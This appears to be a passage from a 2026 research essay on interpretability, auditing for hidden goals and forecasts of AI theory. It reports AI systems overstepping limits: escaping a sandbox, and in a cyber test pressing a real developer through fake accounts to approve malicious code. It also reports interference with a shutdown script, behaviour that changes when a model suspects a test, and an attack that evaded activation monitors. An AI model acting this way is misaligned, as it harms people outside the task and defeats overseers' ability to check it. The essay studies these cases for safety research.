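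Chan argues that toy models of superposition have been more productive than deep learning theory, even though their mathematics is much simpler, and points out that at least one leading AI company uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production. (He co-wrote the papers on modular addition and compact proofs, so he has an interest in this kind of work.) His case is strong if we judge by tools that people use, and muP is the only serious competitor from the theory side. But the toy model supplied little beyond the idea of looking for sparse directions. Sparse autoencoders don't use its more specific predictions, such as the pentagons, and people can find a tool useful without knowing whether its output is faithful to the network.

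### How researchers choose their cases

Toy models are attractive because we can explain every part of them. In these three cases, no complete explanation carried over to a large model. Induction heads recur in large models as a component, Fourier features recur as a way of representing numbers, and superposition inspired a tool. An alignment method that relied on a complete explanation of a toy network would need more than these partial results to carry over.

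Induction heads and Fourier features are also more favorable than typical cases. They are famous partly because researchers found something like them in large models, and a finding that held only in a toy model would probably have attracted little attention. Nobody has a list of all the findings that researchers tried to carry over, so these two successes could have come from three attempts or three hundred. They show that transfer is possible but are almost no evidence of how often it happens.

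Researchers built the toy model of superposition to explain neurons with several meanings, which they had already seen in real networks. The model's success in reproducing such neurons therefore counts for much less than a prediction made beforehand would.

Researchers choose easy behaviours as well. Gao and colleagues wrote tasks with unambiguous answers and picked three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple. Addition is popular because we know the correct algorithm and can check for it. Deception has no formula, and a model might deceive people in many ways that share no compact circuit. In DeepMind's report and Drori's experiments, people who had worked with a method published evidence against it, which is some protection against excessive optimism. But they too studied behaviours that someone could define and label.

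The bracket-counting result is stronger evidence than you might expect from such a simple task, because Gao and colleagues derived the failure from the circuit before they looked for it, and then found it in dense models that they hadn't used to find the circuit. Those models were still small. We would learn far more about transfer from testing a similar prediction about something like honesty in a frontier model than from finding another familiar circuit in a larger network.

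## What interpretability has shown in frontier models

Researchers can now trace parts of a commercial language model's computation, though only for one prompt at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. It uses attribution graphs, which show how the features active on a prompt influence one another and the model's next token.

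### Building a replacement model

Haiku's neurons respond to too many unrelated things for anyone to trace them directly. The method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in a companion paper, therefore traces a more readable substitute. The researchers build it in stages:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the outputs of the model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.
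2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers and keep the original attention layers. This is the replacement model.
3. For the prompt they want to study, they fix the attention patterns at the values these had in the original model. They also add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, the contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its contributions.
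5. They delete the least influential features and connections, then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

After the third stage, the substitute gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. This doesn't show that the transcoder is any good, because a useless transcoder with huge error nodes would match just as well.

One of the simplest traces is for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital. Together these activate features for saying "Austin", which suggests that Haiku isn't just recalling a memorised sentence. The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku apparently uses a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

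The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues had to check it in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. Then they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Some of the agreement in such tests is automatic. The intervention holds activations in earlier layers at chosen values, so features there have to change roughly as the graph predicts. Haiku's final answer isn't constrained this way, so "Sacramento" is the most convincing result.

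Another trace shows the model planning, which is closer to what alignment researchers worry about. Haiku had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may have no feature for some of the words, and the researchers can't tell which from the graphs.

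### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an impression, and they add that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues measured coverage more exactly in a smaller model with 18 layers:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the replacement model, without error nodes, picks the same next token | 50% |
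| Share of the important inputs to features and outputs that don't come from error nodes | 80% |
| Share of the influence from prompt to output that passes only through features | 61% |

The first figure comes from prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so it excludes the easiest tokens.

The third figure is lower than the second because an error can enter at any step. The average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps, and 0.8 to the power of 2.3 is about 0.6. By the same rough arithmetic, only about a tenth of the influence along ten-step paths would pass through features alone, so long chains of reasoning would be much harder to trace than the one about Dallas.

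Using a cross-layer transcoder also raises the third figure. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the second figure was nearly the same (78%), but the average path had 3.7 steps and the third figure fell to 37%. On one prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven steps, all of them "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. If the original model goes through those steps, the shorter graph is easier to read but wrong about how the model works. The toy model of transcoders in the previous section had the same fault.

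Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the original model and its substitute and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

The graphs also omit whole kinds of computation. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graphs can't explain why the model attends to one token instead of another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made this continuation more likely. It omits the induction heads, perhaps the best-understood mechanism in small transformers. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) has since extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too.

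By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active unless something familiar in the prompt suppresses them. If a familiar name suppresses them in a question Haiku can't answer correctly, Haiku gives a made-up answer. To explain the mistake, researchers have to guess which inactive features to look for.

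Error nodes cause the most trouble on unusual prompts, where gaps in the explanation are a problem for alignment. When someone wrote a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors and the researchers couldn't trace why it refused. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such a prompt is unlike the text they trained the transcoder on.

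Lindsey and colleagues think their method would very likely miss a computation that mattered for safety, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains something dangerous, and a search would find it 25% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8%. If the search would find it 99% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

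### Searching for a planted goal

To measure how often a search finds a model's problems, researchers need models whose problems they already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one in 2025. They trained a language model on made-up documents about the supposed biases of reward models, which act as graders in reinforcement learning. One document claimed, for instance, that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on most of these biases and to deny doing so. It also acted on the biases they had left out of this second stage, which suggested that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

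Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send prompts, as a customer would, and did not find it.

Sparse autoencoders helped teams find a model's hidden objective in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", which is often cited as a success for interpretability. But the successful teams also searched the training data and tricked the model in conversation, for instance by having it write the user's side. The teams given the model's weights were also given its training data, so comparing them with the team that had neither can't show how much looking inside the model contributed. The training data also contained documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit, which is more help than an auditor could expect with a goal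 that arose by accident.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs on a model with the same planted goal. The model's features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation, including those where no bias was relevant. In one test, a user asked for a list of top law schools. Among 50 continuations of the model's answer, 42% told the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime and 56% urged them to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

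When the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, however, the bias features contributed only weakly. Most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features, which training had apparently connected directly to chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but the example shows that a goal can produce habits that no longer depend on it. An auditor who found and removed the goal might therefore not remove all the behaviour it had produced.

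Later experiments used AI agents as auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent found the planted goal in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is a larger test with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model in varied ways. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent.

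Success in *AuditBench* also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples, and training a model to hide its behaviour made the audit harder still. The 2025 experiment began with documents, so its target was probably one of the easier ones. We therefore can't apply the success rate for one kind of planted goal to another kind, let alone to a goal that nobody planted.

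### Internal evidence in the assessments of 2026

Anthropic now uses evidence from inside its models when it assesses them before release. Its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview used a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the assessment, the autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients to estimate which of these features affected the model's behavior.

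Interpretability can provide evidence about whether a model knew an action was wrong, which the action alone doesn't show. When Claude Mythos 5 sometimes did reckless or destructive things to finish a user's task, Anthropic concluded from the model's internals that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Clearer instructions might have solved the problem if the model had misunderstood its permissions, but they would help much less with a model that knows an action is wrong and does it anyway.

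Evidence from a model's internals is still only one part of the case for releasing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four claims, which concern experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment, the particular training these models received, and the results of the alignment assessment.

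The claim about training concerns what training selects for, and Anthropic judges it only "somewhat unlikely" that training produced such a misalignment. Nobody has a theory for calculating that probability. Anthropic's report also lists ways the whole argument could fail, including that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low", because of recent disclosures about what models had done during cybersecurity tests. The year's most important revision therefore came from seeing models misbehave, not from first finding something inside them.

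Anthropic kept the rating at "low" when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the rating, but he calls decisions about these risk categories "a function of vibes" because the company gathers a lot of data and then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.

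### When a model suspects a test

Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure for Mythos 5 was 39%. The drop may reflect a large improvement in alignment, but it might also occur only because the model suspects it is being tested, a suspicion Mythos 5.2 expresses more often than other recent Claude models do.

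AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in the UK institute's own tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an aligned model passes a test 99% of the time. A deceptive model also passes 99% of the time if it suspects a test, but only 50% of the time if it doesn't. If the deceptive model is suspicious in 10% of tests, 20 passes in a row favour the aligned model by a factor of about 130,000. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, the factor is only 1.5. Good behaviour in such tests is therefore poor evidence either way unless someone can show that the suspicion makes no difference. The example doesn't imply that Mythos 5.2 is deceptive.

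Developers can check whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, another set of notes, reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

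The figures of 29%, 43% and 96% come from different tests and measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The comparison among the last four Claude models is more informative, and it shows awareness clearly rising. But cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 assessment reports little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the change was for better or worse.

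Both directions are possible. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented being in a test, suppressed them, and ran some of the tests again. In some cases the model behaved worse, so its awareness had apparently been improving its results. (The assessment of Mythos Preview included experiments of this kind too, according to Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.)

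An incident in July 2026 suggests the opposite effect. AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise, to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

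In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people if the investigators asked it directly.

This makes the model's written reasoning hard to interpret. A model that writes "This is only a test" could be sincerely mistaken, or it could be making an excuse for something it was going to do anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it believes it is in a simulation. That seems right, but it doesn't help them interpret good behaviour, which developers rely on when they release a model.

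Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI, which both studied the incident, disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. A theory of what training selects might settle the question, and so might a reliable way to switch off a model's belief that it is being tested, without changing anything else.

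AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing and monitoring AI systems might become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported, based on AISI's tests, that many properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

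### Full explanation or useful tools

Interpretability researchers disagree about what to do with such incomplete tools. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Its essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that progress towards that goal has been disappointing and that AGI may arrive too soon to wait for a full explanation. The team's poor results with sparse autoencoders contributed to this view. The essay also argues that researchers should test their methods on tasks with a measurable result, because they easily fool themselves about whether they understand a network.

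The team advises choosing a problem that matters for safety and trying the simplest method first. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with a script meant to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. They read the model's reasoning, changed the instructions, and found that the model had mostly been confused about whether finishing its task took priority. When the instructions made clear that shutdown came first, it stopped interfering. They did not need a map of the network to find this out. The team's essay also cites the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case where a simple technique, suppressing a single concept, helped with an actual release.

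Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the sparse transformers in the previous section, defended the ambitious approach the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks people have greatly exaggerated its death, and that researchers can measure progress on it by checking whether the circuits they find are getting smaller and more faithful to the network. He also expects a real understanding of how networks work to carry over to new situations better than a tool fitted to one problem. The Alignment Research Center is at least as ambitious, though it wants an algorithm to produce the explanations.

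The two sides share many of their methods. Neuronpedia describes a joint effort by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other organisations to reproduce and extend attribution graphs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That aim is practical, but achieving it would require something close to the ambitious kind of understanding.

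The events of 2026 support Nanda's position on what is useful now. All the internal evidence in the Mythos assessments came from partial tools, such as readings of particular features, and none of it required a complete explanation of any circuit. Such tools can be enough when a developer already knows what the problem is. If a model leaves its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, engineers can find out roughly what it represents internally when it does so, change the training and measure the rate again.

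Results on planted goals may not carry over to problems nobody has seen. A tool that finds 42% of planted goals will find 42% of accidental ones only if the two kinds are alike in the ways that affect detection, and *AuditBench* found large differences even among planted ones. Models can also represent the same thing in a way that a tool doesn't recognise. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues looked for inputs that would make a model comply with harmful requests while its activations still looked harmless to a monitor. In many cases the monitor's detection rate fell from 100% to zero, and the model still complied 90% of the time. The researchers were attacking the monitor on purpose, but training could have a similar effect if developers reward a model for having activations that look harmless.

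Pragmatic tools therefore mostly postpone the need for theory. The delay could be very valuable, since a tool that catches half of the dangerous models is much better than none, and each one it catches gives researchers an example to explain. But a tool's failure to find a dangerous goal is strong evidence of safety only if there is reason to expect that it would have found one. Theory could provide that reason without explaining the whole network, but it would have to predict when training gives a goal, or a belief such as "this is a test", a representation that the tool can find, and when training spreads it across the network in a form that the tool misses.

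## Forecasts, and whether AI will supply the missing theory

Several researchers have put dates or probabilities on when people will understand AI well enough. We can compare these with AGI forecasts if we keep track of what each forecaster means by "understand" and "AGI".

### When people expect to understand AI

In October 2023, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. Of the 912 researchers who answered, only 20% thought this more likely than not. The median answer was "unlikely", which covered probabilities from 10% to 40%. For 2043, they asked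 a less demanding question, whether at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, and the median answer was an even chance.

Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and the question isn't quite the one that matters for alignment, because an AI could correctly explain every choice it had made without anyone being able to predict its next one. Still, the respondents' pessimism looks justified so far. As Levine points out, newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing it down, so people can read less of their reasoning.

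In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Dario Amodei set a target of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. (Digital Watch's *Researchers believe AI transparency is within reach by 2027* reports that he called the present lack of understanding unprecedented in the history of technology.) His prediction was less ambitious. He would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the diagnosis could come several years too late, and the 2027 target was a call to speed it up.

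With about a year left, the target looks distant. Anthropic's auditing agents found a planted goal in 42% of attempts when they pooled many investigations, and the tools that found it may do worse on goals that nobody planted. It would also be hard to know when someone had reached the target, because showing that a tool detects most of a model's problems requires knowing roughly how many problems the model has.

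Simon and colleagues expect a theory of learning mechanics to solve their ten open problems within a decade, by about 2036. Their forecast doesn't include a theory of language models built up from first principles, which they call a "heavy lift" that will take considerable time.

Christiano gives the Alignment Research Center (ARC) about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that this would require methods that find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, work on models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about behaviour that random sampling can't answer. This is the forecast that comes closest to the standard of bounding rare behaviour. If ARC's approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out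 within six to twelve months, so by August 2027.

He also guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. A commenter objected that existing methods don't align even today's models. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. The other 70–80% therefore includes cases, which he thinks fairly likely, where AI takes over because developers didn't apply existing methods well enough, even though those methods could have worked.

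Christiano expects superhuman AI to arrive before ARC's theory does, but he also thinks people probably don't strictly need that theory to get through the transition safely. He accordingly thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of takeover only slightly, from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

### When people expect AGI

Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, built a simple model with eight parameters to forecast when AI will automate AI research. METR's *Notes* gives the result, which appears in the table below with some older forecasts. Each one is about a different event:

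| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, October 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines could fully take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Kosoy, in her interview with Petillo | AI poses existential risks | "Multiple decades" away |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | Around 2032 |

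The survey's two answers are 69 years apart, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Some of the disagreement about AGI is therefore about wording. Kwa's event is narrower than AGI but is the most relevant one here, because research on deep learning theory is a kind of AI research.

Other evidence suggests that progress has been speeding up. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI completes half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, the time horizon used to double about every seven months, but with more recent models it has doubled every three and a half, or grown about tenfold a year. If an AI's time horizon is one working day and doubles every seven months, it will reach a working year (2,000 hours) in a little over four and a half years.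 At the faster rate, it will take less than two and a half. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found strong evidence of it in three. It attributes this acceleration to reasoning models.

People have mostly underestimated this progress. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September the best models had reached 94%.

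The experts' forecast for mathematics turned out the same way. The question, given in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Each was worth a million dollars, and people had solved one. The institute's expert panel put the probability at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, Bazir reports. AI met that condition in September 2026. This miss fits the pattern Todd found, though a 20% forecast can be reasonable even when the event happens.

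Kosoy forecast "multiple decades" and called it "a little extreme" to expect AGI within ten years. Her forecast now looks too long, but Todd scored benchmarks and revenue over a short period, which is weak evidence about when AI becomes dangerous. If Kwa's model is even roughly right, AI research will be almost entirely automated about four years before Simon and colleagues expect to have solved their open problems.

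We can't score forecasts of understanding the way Todd scored the capability forecasts, because researchers have no agreed measure of understanding. These forecasts could be too optimistic, as forecasts of difficult research often are. But if AI turns out to be good at the research, they could be too pessimistic, for the same reason the capability forecasts were.

### A system that keeps changing

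A theory also has to keep up with the systems it describes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

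Pachocki reports the loss as the logarithm of perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses among when predicting a token. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

The break may not be a permanent sevenfold increase in the rate of progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. The figures are consistent with this: Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then made a huge leap. He mentions, but doubts, Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact.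 Two broader indexes of capability show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this difference, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output.

Whichever explanation is right, it concerns loss, the quantity that theorists understand best. The derivation of scaling laws from the statistics of text predicts how loss falls when a developer adds data and keeps everything else the same. It can't predict when the developer will find a better training recipe and move to a different curve. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have shown what the new models could do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who commented on OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

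Pretraining has improved mostly through better data, at least in small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with every combination of each year's best public recipe and each year's best public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better architectures, optimisers and settings made it 3.7 times more efficient. This is partly good news for theorists, because they have made the most progress on the network and the learning rule, which are changing more slowly. But they have the least theory for data, where most of the improvement comes from. Patel and Han used little computing power and fairly easy tests, so the split could be different at the frontier.

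### What AI has proved

AI's recent record in mathematics is the best reason to expect the theory sooner than all this suggests. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize Problem mentioned above. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of continuous work by one agent. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the same can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao described their proof that month.

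In the same month, an AI-assisted proof confirmed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for prime numbers. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem by showing that some bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps no nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The website Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal model found the counterexample and that a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

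Deep learning theory also has questions of this kind. Wu and colleagues at ARC have a precise conjecture about how the error of their estimates grows with a network's depth. Telgarsky would like a proof that standard networks beat the kernel method at multiplying three entries of a list, and Cohen thought someone could make the bounds for his imitation algorithm much tighter. AI that can settle the invariant subspace problem can probably settle some of these, and could do so within days of being asked.

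Researchers have also automated some proofs in the theory of idealised agents. Levine describes work by Duclaux and colleagues on programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. An automated pipeline writes computer-checkable proofs that particular pairs will cooperate.

AI already does some practical interpretability work too. In experiments described earlier, language models wrote rules for what individual weights do, and agents searched other models for planted goals. Christiano says ARC's researchers now use AI extensively, and ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible.

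### Definitions, and whether they fit

Mathematicians had stated all of those famous problems precisely decades before AI solved them, and a computer could check the proofs. Much of deep learning theory still lacks such precise statements. Nobody has stated precisely what it means for a finite network to approximate an infinite one. Interpretability researchers and theorists define "feature" differently, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Someone, or some AI, has to work out what the right theorems about these ideas are before an AI can prove them.

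In an example from Levine, a tool for proving inequalities produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The proof checker cannot detect this, because it only checks that the proof establishes the statement it was given. A mathematician who reads the statement will usually catch the mistake. A similar mistake would be much harder to catch in a formal version of "this network will not deceive its users", which would have to define deception in terms of activations and outputs.

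Even a theorem with the right definitions may not apply to a real network. If an AI improved the bounds for Cohen's imitation algorithm enough to be useful in practice, the theorem would still assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right about the person it imitates, and no proof could make that true. The standard argument for muP, the rule for transferring learning rates, had a similar weakness. Its main assumption fails early in training, which researchers discovered by measuring real networks rather than by checking the mathematics.

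AI can also measure networks, and here deep learning has an advantage over most sciences. Experiments on small networks are quick and cheap, so researchers can score a proposed definition by how well it predicts something. For instance, AI agents could invent a million alternatives to the local learning coefficient and use the same set of training runs to test how well each one predicts a change in a model's honesty.

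With a million candidates, some would do well by luck, but we can use the bound from statistical learning theory to calculate how many runs would guard against this. Suppose each candidate predicts whether a run will end in an honest model. To be 95% confident that every candidate's score is within ten percentage points of its true accuracy, we need about 875 independent runs, compared with about 185 for a single candidate. So a vast search for definitions is feasible as long as the networks are small.

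Nobody can afford 875 training runs of a frontier model, so the search would find definitions that fit small networks, and we still wouldn't know whether findings about small networks transfer. It would also work badly for rare behaviour, because we can't score candidates on predicting an event that never occurs in any of the runs.

Evidence from AI research suggests caution about this step. In a July report on how to compare agents with human researchers, METR (2026) considered it plausible that agents can solve many toy problems in AI training without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms used at the frontier. In April, METR (2026) examined a public contest in which people and AI agents try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. It is hard to tell whether an agent's idea was new, since it may have appeared in the agent's training data, and the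 record includes only ideas that worked. The contest's small track also starts from a model of 124 million weights, and what helps there may not help at a thousand times the size.

### How far people could trust the results

Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they expect breakthroughs in the theory to come from human scientists working with AI, with human experts involved throughout. For proofs, this forecast already looks a little conservative, though how conservative depends partly on who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes result. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the method and AI agents carried it out, which is close to the collaboration that Simon and colleagues describe.

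Christiano worries about work that no proof checker can grade. He warns that AI's conceptual research may remain "slop", meaning work optimised to look good in the short term. He also expects that AI will struggle to divide research among many agents over a short calendar period, and that people will struggle to understand AI's solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them.

The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes are evidence against the second of these worries, at least where a computer can check the answer. But a finding about software gives some support to the first. In March, METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in a standard benchmark. The models have improved since then, but we should still expect some work to pass the grader and be unacceptable to people wherever the grader captures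 only part of what they want. Graders for conceptual research would capture much less of that than software tests do.

AI could speed up the conceptual work without doing it alone. METR's July report cites researchers' own estimates that AI makes them around two or four times as productive, but it is very cautious about both figures. If the same were true of deep learning theory, the decade that Simon and colleagues expect to need would shrink to five years or two and a half, ending in 2031 or late 2028. Both dates are before Kwa's forecast for the automation of AI research. The calculation is optimistic, because large training runs and human reading don't speed up when a model writes proofs faster.

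Another difficulty arises if the AI that develops the theory is the kind of system the theory is meant to check. Unlike a proof, a definition isn't safe to accept from an untrusted source. A misaligned AI could define deception in a way that excludes its own behavior, and then give a valid proof that no network of its kind is deceptive under that definition.

Simon and colleagues argue that people will need a theory they can read, because some human oversight of AI will remain necessary. Bad definitions are dangerous, which is a good reason for people to be able to read the theorems' statements, though perhaps not the proofs. ARC's plan meets this standard fairly well. Its explanations may be incomprehensible, but they produce a number people can understand, the probability that a catastrophe detector returns 1, though people would still have to trust the detector.

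### Whether the science would come in the wrong order

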